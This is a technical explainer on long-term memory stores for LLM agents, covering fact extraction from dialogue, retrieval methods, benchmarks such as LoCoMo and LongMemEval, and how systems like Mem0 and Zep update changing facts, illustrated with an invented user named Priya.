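# Long-term memory for LLM agents: extracting facts from dialogue and building entity profiles

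## Why agents need a memory store and how one works

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is software that uses such a model to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Many agents talk with the same person over weeks or months, and long-term memory is what lets an agent use in July something the person said in March. Most systems provide it through a memory store, a set of records that the agent keeps outside the model and can consult in later conversations.

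To create memory records, many systems use a model to rewrite the dialogue as atomic facts, which are short statements that each cover one thing and make sense outside the conversation. The system may then combine the facts about one entity (a person, place, object, project or event) into an entity profile, which often also includes inferences. Rewriting makes the material shorter and easier to search, but it can drop a detail that someone later asks about.

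### Why resending the conversation is not enough

An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that hold its general knowledge, and a conversation does not change them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developer documentation for Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program must send the full conversation history with each request. In the documentation's example, a request containing a two-word greeting uses 12 tokens (word fragments that models process as units). The next request contains the greeting, the model's reply and a new question, and uses 30 tokens. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so the feature cannot provide memory over months.

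Apart from its training, a model can draw only on what fits in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) listed a window of 8,000 tokens for GPT-4 at its release, enough for roughly 140 chat messages. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now gives 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Months of ordinary chat fit into that, so the case for a memory store rests less on space than in 2023 and more on cost and reliability.

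When each request resends the whole conversation, the total number of tokens processed grows faster than the conversation itself. If each exchange adds 100 tokens, the thousandth request carries about 100,000 tokens, and the thousand requests together carry about 50 million. Caching the unchanged opening of each request reduces the repeated processing but doesn't eliminate it. Packer and colleagues point out that the model's computation also grows with the square of the input's length, because its attention mechanism relates every token to every other.

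Long inputs make answers less reliable too. Chroma, a database vendor with an interest in the result, tested 18 models for its 2025 report *Context Rot*, and their performance became more erratic as the input grew, even on simple tasks. In *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions about chat histories correctly when it received only the sessions that held the evidence, and 60.6% when it received the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. The effect also depends on the kind of question. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), as the dialogue lengthened, recall of a single fact stated in one place held up, recall of facts spread over time fell steadily, and the ability to respect constraints that a speaker had only implied collapsed.

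The full-context baseline gives the model the whole history and no memory system, and it sometimes does better than the alternatives. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dialogue Time*, compared it with simple passage retrieval, using a mid-sized Qwen3 model. Retrieval scored higher overall (60.8% to 54.8%), but the full history scored higher on questions about facts that had changed (76.9% to 65.4%). Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested 12 memory systems and found that the raw history beat most of them on time-dependent questions, so adding a memory store can make answers worse if the store loses track of dates.

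### An example: three conversations with Priya

Priya and everything she says below are invented.

- On 3 March 2026 Priya tells her assistant that she lives in Porto and is allergic to peanuts, "even traces". Her brother Tomas is training for a marathon.
- On Wednesday 13 May she says that Tomas hurt his knee "last Friday" and withdrew from the race.
- On 2 July she says that she has signed a lease in Ghent. She also mentions refusing a dinner because the restaurant could not vouch for its kitchen.

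These conversations are short but awkward to store. "Last Friday" can be resolved to 8 May only if the system knows when Priya said it. Su and colleagues distinguish dialogue time, when somebody says something, from event time, when it happens, and many systems file a memory under dialogue time alone. Tomas's training was current in March but outdated in May. The lease suggests a move, but Priya hasn't said that she has left Porto. She also doesn't say why the kitchen mattered. The likely reason is the peanut allergy, but a system can infer this only by using a remark she made four months earlier.

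### From conversation to answer

Researchers divide the process differently. Wu and colleagues use three stages (indexing, retrieval and reading), while Zhou and colleagues use four modules, one of which maintains the store as facts change. The common sequence is extraction, storage, retrieval and answering.

Extraction and storage happen at write time, when the system builds or changes the store. After a session, a model reads the dialogue and writes records such as "Priya is allergic to peanuts, even traces" and "Priya's brother Tomas hurt his knee on 8 May 2026". The extraction prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) includes the statement "missing a fact means it's lost forever". This is true if the system discards the conversation, but a system can also store verbatim chunks, which are exact passages of the original dialogue,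 and give each fact a provenance link, a pointer to the turns it came from. Before saving a new fact, many systems compare it with similar records and decide whether to add it, replace an old record or do nothing.

Retrieval and answering happen at read time, when a question comes in. Retrieval selects a few stored records, and a model called the reader answers the question from those records instead of the whole history. If the right record is missing, the reader can guess or abstain (decline to answer).

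Most systems search by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists; the embedding model that Yuan and colleagues used produces 1,536 numbers per text. The system computes an embedding for every record at write time and one for the question at read time. It then compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v* when one treats them as arrows in space:

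cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96.

Keyword search works on the words themselves. Its standard scoring formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each word *w* of the question that also occurs in the record *d*:

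score = Σ IDF(*w*) × *f* (*k₁* + 1) / (*f* + *k₁* (1 − *b* + *b* × |*d*| / *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the record, |*d*| is the record's length, *L* is the average length in the store, and *k₁* and *b* are constants that the developer sets. IDF(*w*) is large for words that few records contain, so a rare word counts for more than a common one. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a long record gains no advantage from length alone.

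Keyword search and embedding search miss different records. The question "Can Priya eat satay?" shares only her name with her allergy record, so BM25 has little to match, but an embedding may well place satay near peanuts. Keyword search is better suited to a question about Tomas, since an embedding can blur an exact name. Yuan and colleagues combined both searches and had an LLM rescore the pooled results more carefully, a step known as reranking.

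Whatever the method, the system usually passes only the *k* highest-scoring records, called the top-*k*, to the model. Yuan and colleagues set *k* to 5. A small *k* can leave out a fact needed for the answer, and a large one brings back the problem of long inputs. The right amount depends on the model that reads the records. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, a small Llama model got sharply worse beyond 3,000 tokens of retrieved text, while GPT-4o was still improving past 20,000.

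### Where these systems came from

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built an early store of this kind for a companion chatbot. It held dated dialogue, daily event summaries and a running description of the user's personality, and it searched the dialogue turns and event summaries by embedding. It could also forget memories, modelling the retention of each as *R* = e^(−*t*/*S*), where *t* is the time since the memory was last used and *S* is its strength. *S* starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the system recalls the memory, which also resets *t* to zero. One unit of time after last use, retention is 0.37 for a memory with strength 1 and 0.61 for one with strength 2. Zhong and colleagues called this model of forgetting exploratory and highly simplified.

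MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues published the same year, borrowed its design from operating systems. It treats the context window like a computer's working memory and outside storage like its disk, and the model moves text between them by calling functions. When the window is nearly full, MemGPT inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. It then removes older messages, leaves a summary in their place and keeps the originals searchable. Packer and colleagues tested this on questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the sessions and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full text. Each session had only about a dozen messages, so the gap is due more to what the summary lost than to the length of the history.

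Neither system relied mainly on atomic facts. In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave an early sign that such facts might work well. They report on their project page that retrieval did particularly well once they had turned the dialogues into a database of assertions about each speaker. Fact extraction became a standard design in 2025, with systems such as Mem0 and Memory-R1. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory layer for commercial agents, and *Memory-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to manage the store.

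### The two tests behind most results

Maharana and colleagues also created LoCoMo, the older of the two tests that most later papers use. They gave pairs of LLM agents personas and timelines of life events, let them talk, and had human annotators check and edit the conversations. The first release had 50 conversations. Maharana explained on the project's GitHub page that the published benchmark keeps only the 10 longest. According to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), these conversations average 27 sessions, 588 turns and about 17,400 tokens. The roughly 200 questions about each conversation can share one memory store.

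Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval around chats between a user and an assistant. Its standard version, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens. For each question, they wrote out the evidence, had a model work it indirectly into a chat (for example, a user reveals a new car by asking about car insurance), and hid the resulting sessions among unrelated ones. A memory system has to process about 57 million tokens of history to complete LongMemEval-S, compared with about 174,000 for LoCoMo.

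The table gives the question types, with the LoCoMo counts from *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) and the LongMemEval-S counts from *ContextFact* (2026). The examples come from the Priya dialogue.

| Test | Question type | Number | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Single-hop | 841 | One fact: what is Priya allergic to? |
| LoCoMo | Adversarial | 446 | A misleading question: which race was Priya training for? |
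| LoCoMo | Temporal | 321 | Dates and order: when did Tomas hurt his knee? |
| LoCoMo | Multi-hop | 282 | Several facts from different places: in which cities has Priya had a home or a lease? |
| LoCoMo | Open-domain | 96 | The dialogue plus general knowledge: is satay safe for Priya? |
| LongMemEval-S | Multi-session | 133 | Evidence from several sessions: why might Priya have refused the dinner? |
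| LongMemEval-S | Temporal reasoning | 133 | Dates and intervals: how long after the injury did Priya mention it? |
| LongMemEval-S | Knowledge update | 78 | The current state: is Tomas still running? |
| LongMemEval-S | Single-session, user | 70 | Something the user said in one session |
| LongMemEval-S | Single-session, assistant | 56 | Something the assistant said in one session |
| LongMemEval-S | Single-session, preference | 30 | A suggestion that takes account of what the user has said |

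Thirty of the LongMemEval-S questions, spread over these types, rest on a false premise and test whether the system declines to answer. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but many papers, including *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), leave out the adversarial ones and score only the remaining 1,540. Papers also label the question types differently. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) uses "open-domain" for the 841 questions that others call single-hop.

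A judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong, and accuracy is the share marked right. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, with separate instructions for different question types. On temporal questions, the judge allows a one-day error in a count of days. On knowledge updates, it accepts an answer that also mentions the old fact, as long as the new one is there. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 30 questions of each type, using answers from two models. Agreement averaged at least 97% and was lowest, at 90%, on some of the preference and abstention questions.

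The older alternative is F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "8 May 2026", the correct answer "the Friday before 13 May" scores 0.25 and the wrong answer "9 May 2026" scores 0.67. F1 is still in use. The testing software EvalScope scores *LoCoMo* with rule-based F1 and no judge, while *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) reports F1 beside the average of three runs of a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the questions, readers, judges and measures differ so much.

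## Turning dialogue into atomic facts

To extract facts, the system splits a transcript into pieces, sends each piece to a model with instructions, and stores the output as a list of records. Most of the instructions deal with sentences that are clear in conversation but not on their own. For example, the model has to replace "he" in "he withdrew" with a name, and "last Friday" with a date.

### Cutting the dialogue into pieces

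The simplest approach is to divide a dialogue by exchange or by session. *ActMem* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extracts facts from one exchange at a time, meaning a user's message and the agent's reply. More often, systems process a whole session at once. The model can't easily tell who "he" is from a single exchange if the person was named ten messages earlier, but it has more text in which to miss something when it processes a whole session. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested intervals from every two turns up to a full session and found that larger memory stores scored only slightly better on a combined measure of completeness and correctness.

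Overlapping windows are a compromise. A window is a fixed number of consecutive turns, and each window repeats the last few turns of the one before, so that a reference near the cut keeps some of its context. The number of windows is

N = ⌈(*T* − *l*) / *s*⌉ + 1

where *T* is the number of turns, *l* is the length of a window, *s* is the stride (the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next), and the brackets mean rounding up. To test a system called SimpleMem on LoCoMo, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses windows of 40 messages that overlap by two, so the stride is 38. For a conversation of 600 turns, (600 − 40) / 38 is about 14.7, which rounds up to 15, and adding one gives 16 windows. The last begins at turn 571 and holds only 30 turns. *DimMem* (2026) uses windows of 25 turns with an overlap of five for LoCoMo, which would cut the same conversation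 into 30.

Overlapping windows can produce duplicate facts because the model sees some turns twice. The prompt in *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) labels every line as new or overlapping and restricts extraction to the new lines, with the old ones included only to explain references. *DimMem* applies the same rule. *EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the model the last records from the previous window.

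A fixed window can still split a story across two windows. In *FTA-Mem* (2026), which deals with emotional-support conversations, a model marks where topics change. The system stores the finished segments and starts the next window at the beginning of the unfinished one. It is unclear whether this requires a model. Zhou and colleagues compared a simple heuristic with an LLM for dividing dialogue by topic in the MemoChat system. The LLM scored slightly higher on LoCoMo (34.4 to 33.5 in F1), but the heuristic scored higher on LongMemEval (18.6 to 15.9 in ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording).

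### What the model has to write

*AtomMem* (Yao, Li et al., 2026) defines an atomic fact as the smallest piece of "high-value information" that a reader can understand without the conversation. Each fact makes a single coherent statement and stays faithful to the dialogue. Most of these criteria are easy to check against a transcript, but whether a fact is "high-value" is harder to check because it depends on what somebody will ask later.

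Developers handle that uncertainty in opposite ways. Yao and colleagues tell the model to ignore greetings, fillers, repetitions and questions that contain no information, and to return an empty list if nothing remains. Liu and colleagues ask for complete coverage, including every title, brand, pet's name, gift and exact number, with at least 15 entries per window. This minimum helps keep the model from extracting too few facts, but it may also lead the model to pad the list when the conversation contains little information. A fixed prompt is unlikely to suit every kind of dialogue, so *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) adjusts the prompt automatically.

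Some evidence favors keeping more of the dialogue. Zhou and colleagues ran a system called MemOS in a light extraction mode and a finer, more selective one. On LoCoMo, the light mode scored 40.8 in F1 and the finer mode scored 5.0, although the finer mode did better on LongMemEval (30.2 to 26.1 in ROUGE-L). They conclude that selective extraction discards context that later reasoning needs. But 5.0 is so low that something specific to the finer mode may have failed on LoCoMo, so the result is weaker evidence about selectivity in general.

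Liu and colleagues' system also retries failed calls, splits a window into 15-turn pieces if it is too long for the model, and compares the records with keywords from the source text, extracting again where something is missing. Removing these three safeguards together lowered F1 on LoCoMo from 54.3 to 31.1, more than removing any other component did. Part of that drop may come from calls that failed and were not retried.

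The next step is to replace pronouns and other references with names. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user talks about extreme sports and then refers to "these activities". An extractor that read the dialogue in a single pass copied "these activities" into the record, and a later search for skydiving or climbing would be unlikely to find it.

Relative dates need a starting point. The prompt in *SimpleMem* (2026) has the model convert expressions such as "last week" into ISO 8601 dates (2026-05-08, for example), counting from the start of the window. This works as long as a window stays within one day. But Priya's three conversations would fit into a single 40-message window. If that window started on 3 March, a model that followed the rule literally would put Tomas's injury on Friday 27 February, ten weeks too early. *DimMem* avoids the problem by using the timestamp of each turn.

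Even when a relative date is interpreted from the right starting point, the result can be awkward. In a training example from Yao and colleagues, Emma says on 17 May 2023 that she got an A "last Friday", and the reference answer dates the exam to "the Friday before May 17, 2023". That is correct and means the model doesn't have to calculate the date, but a search for 12 May would miss it.

Finally, the system attaches information that helps it find and manage the fact. A record in AtomMem has seven fields:

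- an identifier
- the text of the fact
- its embedding
- the people involved
- keywords
- the time
- a list of related events, which starts empty

*DimMem* adds fields for the type of memory, the location, the reason and the purpose, and leaves a field blank when the dialogue doesn't support a value. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* adds the first and last source turn, so each fact can be traced back to the dialogue. The model usually returns all the fields as JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read.

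Yao and colleagues measured how much the extractor matters by changing it while keeping the retrieval method and the reader the same. The table shows the percentage of LoCoMo answers that the judge marked correct.

| Extractor | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | Open-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that delete fillers and split sentences | 48.5 | 42.9 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-14B with a prompt | 65.2 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 47.9 |
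| GPT-4o with a prompt | 65.6 | 53.6 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 67.7 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 52.1 |

The rules leave pronouns and dates as they are, so much of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from making each fact understandable on its own. The differences between the models are much smaller. The extra training used 4,352 examples, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected. The dialogues were generated in the same way as LoCoMo's, with different characters, so the extra training also exposed the model to the style of the test.

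### The Priya dialogue as records

Extracting the three conversations by hand gives seven facts. A real system would give turn numbers in the last column.

| Fact | Type | People | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya lives in Porto. | State | Priya | True on 3 March 2026 | 3 March |
| Priya is allergic to peanuts, even in traces. | State | Priya | True on 3 March 2026 | 3 March |
| Priya's brother Tomas is training for a marathon. | State | Tomas, Priya | True on 3 March 2026 | 3 March |
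| Priya's brother Tomas hurt his knee on 8 May 2026. | Event | Tomas, Priya | 8 May 2026 | 13 May |
| Priya's brother Tomas withdrew from the marathon he was training for. | Event | Tomas, Priya | By 13 May 2026 | 13 May |
| Priya has signed a lease in Ghent. | Event | Priya | By 2 July 2026 | 2 July |
| Priya refused a dinner because the restaurant could not vouch for its kitchen. | Event | Priya | By 2 July 2026 | 2 July |

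Priya mentioned the injury on Wednesday 13 May, so "last Friday" was 8 May. She gave no date for the withdrawal, the lease or the refusal, so the records give only the latest possible date for each. Recording the day of the conversation as the date of the event would add a fact she didn't state.

The fifth record combines information from two sessions. In May, Priya said only that Tomas had withdrawn from "the race". To write "marathon", the model needs the March conversation, or the record made from it, in its input. A system that extracts facts from each session in isolation would have to store "the race". The record about his training stays in the list for now because outdated facts are handled when the store is updated.

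The second record shows that omitting one small detail can turn a good fact into a bad one. "Priya has a peanut allergy" is true, names the right person, makes sense alone and would correctly answer the question "What is Priya allergic to?" But an agent choosing a restaurant from that record could pick one that leaves peanuts out of her dish and uses them in the next pan. "Priya is allergic to peanuts, even in traces" is three words longer and prevents this mistake.

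Facts split too finely can lose the context needed to understand them. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the sentence "Sarah has a meeting on Sep. 25 at the Oracle office" becomes three statements, one of which is "The meeting is at the Oracle office," which doesn't identify the meeting on its own. They split sentences this way only to check them, then recombine the pieces. If a system stored "Even traces are dangerous" as a separate fact, the record would be useless because it doesn't identify the substance.

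### Free text or a fixed schema

The facts in the table are free sentences with a few fixed labels. Some systems instead extract facts into a schema, which defines in advance the kinds of object the store can hold, the fields each has and the values allowed. Zhou and colleagues classify memory systems by their use of a schema. Mem0 writes free statements such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free", while Zep writes typed links, so Priya's home would become a LIVES_IN link from Priya to Porto.

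Free text can hold anything Priya says, including "even traces", but the system can't detect when the model omits those words. An allergy schema with a required field for the smallest harmful amount would expose the omission. If the designer hadn't thought of that field, though, there would be no place to store the detail. A schema moves much of the guessing about what will matter from the model to the designer.

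Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, argue for schemas. They work for xmemory, the company whose product they test. In their example, a user tried the database Postgres, found it too slow and switched to Redis. Their schema has fields for the component, the database and its status, so the store lists Redis as active and Postgres as rejected. The agent can later look up the current database instead of interpreting the old conversation again.

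They argue that a model shouldn't fill in such a record in one go, because a single wrong field can make the whole record unusable. If *qᵢ* is the chance that field *i* is right, given that all the earlier fields are right, then the chance that a record with *m* fields is entirely right is

*q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₘ*

With 20 fields and a 97% chance of getting each one right, the chance of a fully correct record is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Their system therefore works in stages, deciding first whether an object is present, then which of its fields the text mentions, and then what their values are. It checks the result of each stage and repeats only what fails. If each field gets two attempts, the chance of a fully correct record rises to (1 − 0.03²)²⁰, or about 0.98.

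That figure assumes that the checks catch every wrong value and a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect facts can pass their checks. For example, "walnuts" has the right type and format for Priya's allergy field even if she isn't allergic to them.

The results are good, but they don't clearly show that the staged system is superior. On a set of insurance claims, the staged system with a second model as judge got every field right in 62.67% of documents, compared with 61.67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a single pass. The standard deviations over ten runs were 4.9 and 3.6 points, so the two are effectively level. The other single-pass models scored between 34% and 44%, and the staged system without the judge scored 50%. The evidence is stronger for the argument about whole records, since Gemini scored 97.17% in F1 on individual fields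 but still made at least one mistake in more than a third of the documents.

The advantage was larger when Petrov and colleagues tested complete memory systems. On invented records of employees, students, patients and bank clients, which changed over time, xmemory had an F1 score of 97.10%, while four competing products scored between 80.16% and 87.24%. In a test on shared restaurant bills, xmemory answered 95.2% of questions correctly, compared with 73.75% for the best competitor. Both tests suit a schema because the information started out in regular fields. Zep finished last in both, yet it had the highest judged accuracy on LongMemEval when Zhou and colleagues compared systems on ordinary chats. A schema looks like a sound choice for bookings, bills and medication lists, but there is much less evidence that it suits something like a remark about a restaurant kitchen.

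### Extracting before anyone knows the question

With either format, the system extracts facts before it receives the questions they will help answer. If it waited, it would have to read the whole history for each question. Extraction at write time happens once, usually in the background, and many later questions can use the result.

The price is that nothing can bring back a discarded detail if the system keeps only the facts. Petrov and colleagues express this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

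*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

Here *X* is the conversation, *Z* is the set of records made from it, *A* is the answer to a future question, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that the records can't reveal more about the answer than the conversation does. It doesn't measure how much information is lost, or whether a model makes better use of a short record than a long transcript. In one test by Yang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 74.13% with the raw dialogue to 50.66% with facts extracted in a single pass.

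They respond with ProMem, a system that returns to the dialogue before it finalises the records. One model writes a first draft. A second works through the same dialogue separately and lists events, small details such as times and places, and relations between the events. ProMem then makes two main checks:

1. To find omissions, it compares the embedding of each event with those of all the draft records. If the best cosine similarity is 0.6 or lower, it treats the event as missing and adds it.
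2. To find errors, it matches each record to the most relevant turn and asks a small language model whether the record follows from that turn, contradicts it or does neither. It splits a doubtful record into single statements and tests each one. An LLM corrects or deletes those that fail.

ProMem also adds relations that the records don't already make clear, and attaches the small details to events from the same turn.

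Suppose the draft leaves out the dinner Priya refused and puts Tomas's marathon under her name. The first check should restore the dinner, and the second should catch the misattributed marathon. Neither is likely to restore the missing "even traces" to "Priya has a peanut allergy", because that record is close enough to the full statement to count as covered and follows from what she said, so it counts as correct. Only the separate list of details could preserve that phrase.

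Yang and colleagues tested ProMem on HaluMem, a benchmark with annotations for what memory systems miss or make up. All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Reference facts found | Records correct | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass extraction | 54.03 | 92.64 | 50.60 |
| ProMem | 81.37 | 94.68 | 63.43 |
| ProMem without the check for omissions | 69.48 | 94.51 | 58.45 |
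| ProMem without the check for errors | 80.84 | 93.43 | 60.35 |
| ProMem without attached details | 80.91 | 94.48 | 57.80 |
| MemOS | 84.81 | 86.25 | 67.23 |

Single-pass extraction's errors were mostly omissions, since over 92% of what it wrote was correct. Attaching the details hardly changed the share of reference facts found, but removing them reduced answer quality the most. A system can therefore score well on completeness and still lack the detail a question depends on.

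MemOS found more facts than ProMem and made more errors, but it also answered more questions correctly. Its retrieval seems to explain most of that lead. When Yang and colleagues put ProMem's records into MemOS and left the rest of the system unchanged, MemOS's accuracy rose from 67.23% to 68.46%.

With GPT-4o-mini, the checks flagged 108 of 1,284 facts as unsupported and found 80 of 682 events missing from the draft. With the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, they flagged 348 of 2,199 facts and found 114 missing events. ProMem used about 11,590 tokens and 21 seconds per session, while Mem0 used about 10,020 tokens, a modest overhead for a job that runs once in the background.

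### Characteristic errors

Dropped qualifiers are hard to spot because the shortened record is usually still true. Yang and colleagues describe a user whose friends gave her insights and emotional support while she moved to a new job. Mem0 stored only the job change. When asked what part her friends had played, it could say only that they were a "positive influence". Petrov and colleagues list other details that summaries tend to lose, including exact values, units, negation and rejected options.

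A lost negation can reverse a preference. People name what they are refusing, so a careless extraction may record the thing without the refusal. "Priya has a dinner planned at a restaurant" would be a bad summary of her July conversation, and an agent might help her book a table because of it. Checking the record against the dialogue has a good chance of catching this error, because the two contradict each other. The status field in the Postgres example also helps, because it can mark an option as rejected.

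Developers have to decide how freely a model should infer facts that the dialogue only implies. Liu and colleagues tell the model to state implied facts directly, while Yao and colleagues warn it against unsupported speculation. An overly cautious model misses a new car that somebody mentions only by asking about insurance, but one that infers too freely turns Priya's lease into "Priya moved to Ghent", which she never said. A model that sees only the July session can't link the refused dinner to the allergy, so the safest course is to store the refusal with its stated reason and leave the connection to a later step.

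The model can also attribute a fact to the wrong person. Priya is talking, but Tomas is the runner, and the model could easily write "Priya is training for a marathon". LoCoMo's adversarial questions test for such errors. Some prompts make them more likely. For example, the prompt that produces ProMem's first draft says the user's name must always be the subject, in place of "User", "He", "She" or "I". If the model applies that rule literally to "He hurt his knee", it will record that Priya hurt her knee.

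Memory systems often fail to record what the assistant said. Priya might ask in July, for example, for the name of a physiotherapist the assistant recommended for Tomas in May. On LongMemEval questions about the assistant's earlier statements, Yang and colleagues found that simple retrieval from the original text answered 98.21% correctly, compared with 42.67% for ProMem, 32.14% for a system called LightMem and 30.86% for Mem0. The extraction instructions are a likely cause, at least for ProMem, whose draft prompt asks for facts about the user. AtomMem's prompt covers whatever the current message contains, and the system scored 76.79% in a separate test by Yao and colleagues.

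This weakness may not show in overall scores. Zhou and colleagues changed LightMem to store the raw text of both speakers' turns instead of only the user's. F1 on LoCoMo rose from 38.9 to 39.7, and ROUGE-L on LongMemEval stayed at 31.4. Few LongMemEval questions are about something the assistant said, so a system can fail most of them and still score almost as well overall.

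## Updating the store when facts change

When extraction produces a new fact, the store may already hold something on the same subject. If Priya mentions her peanut allergy a second time, another record would be a duplicate. If the store already contains "Priya has a peanut allergy" and she now adds that even traces cause a reaction, the system should combine the two. If she moves house, her old address is no longer current, but it is still a correct record of where she lived before the move.

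Some changes are harder to spot because nobody states them. Tomas's withdrawal from the race makes "Tomas is training for a marathon" doubtful, although Priya says nothing about his training. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark for such cases, in which a later remark makes an old memory invalid without referring to it. A change can also affect other records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The agent has to reconsider not only the address but also its restaurant suggestions and its assumptions about commuting.

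Suppose Priya tells the assistant on 20 August 2026 that she moved to Ghent on 1 August.

### Mem0's four operations

The 2025 version of Mem0, as Chhikara and colleagues describe it, works through every exchange in four steps:

1. A model extracts facts from the latest pair of messages. For context, it also sees a summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before the pair.
2. For each new fact, the system searches the store by embedding and retrieves the ten most similar memories.
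3. A model compares the new fact with those ten and chooses one of four operations.
4. The system carries out the operation and goes on to the next fact.

| Operation | When the model should choose it | Effect on the store | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | No stored memory has the same meaning | Saves the new fact under a new identifier | Priya refused a dinner |
| UPDATE | The new fact adds to a stored one | Replaces the old text if the new text contains more information | "Even traces" joins the peanut allergy |
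| DELETE | The new fact contradicts a stored one | Removes the old memory | Ghent contradicts Porto |
| NOOP (no operation) | The store already has the fact, or it is irrelevant | None | Priya mentions her allergy again |

In the published pseudocode, DELETE removes the contradicted memory but doesn't save the fact that contradicted it. A program that followed it literally would delete "Priya lives in Porto" on 20 August and have no record of where she lives. A working system has to either add the new fact after the deletion or use UPDATE to replace the old city with the new one.

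The second step is also a weak point, because the model can resolve a contradiction only if the old fact is among the ten memories it receives. A new address will usually resemble the old one closely enough for the old one to be included, but a remark that changes a fact indirectly may not resemble that fact at all.

Developers also have to decide how readily the model should rewrite a fact. Yao and colleagues tested two rules on the same facts from LoCoMo. The first changed a stored fact only when a new one logically conflicted with it, and made 301 updates. The second rewrote a fact whenever new information changed or extended it, and made 959. The second rule scored lower on every measure. The model can drop a detail such as "even traces" each time it rewrites a fact, which may explain part of the difference. Mem0's UPDATE is closer to the second rule, since it covers additions as well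 as conflicts.

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested a more drastic kind of rewriting. An agent read chat sessions one at a time and kept notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session without being able to revisit earlier ones. For LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions, GPT-5.4 was given only the sessions that held the evidence. It answered 92% correctly from the full text and 77% from its notes. For a question about where someone called Rachel had moved, the correct answer was "the suburbs", but the agent's notes no longer mentioned her.

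Longer histories made this much worse. When the number of sessions rose from about two to about 48, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 25 of the questions fell from 68% to 28%, and making the notes 24 times as long didn't improve it. Patel attributes the losses to poor handling of changed facts. But every question was about a changed fact, so the ordinary loss of detail in short notes could also explain them. Reinforcement learning on invented timelines helped a little, raising a small Qwen model's score from 7 to 13 of the 78 questions.

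### Zep's two timelines

When a fact changes, Zep keeps the old one and records when it stopped being true. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the company that sells the system, describes the links between entities, such as the one from Priya to Porto, as the edges of a graph. Zep also keeps the original messages and links each fact to its source.

Every edge can have four dates. Two record when the fact became true in the world and when it stopped being true. The other two record when the system stored the fact and when it stopped treating it as current. The design comes from temporal databases. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a similar system, explains that the first pair can show what was true in 2019, for example, while the second can show what the system would have returned in March, before a correction arrived.

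On 20 August, Zep would handle Priya's news as follows:

1. A model extracts "Priya lives in Ghent" and works out the start date, 1 August, from what she said and the date of the message.
2. The system finds existing edges with related meanings, and a model checks them for contradictions.
3. If an old fact contradicts the new one and their periods overlap, the system sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date.

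The store then contains two edges:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya lives in Porto | 3 March 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| Priya lives in Ghent | 1 August 2026 | (open) | 20 August 2026 | (open) |

The two timelines differ between 1 and 20 August, when Priya had already moved but the assistant had no information about the move. If it gave a courier the Porto address on 10 August, the last two columns show why it made that mistake.

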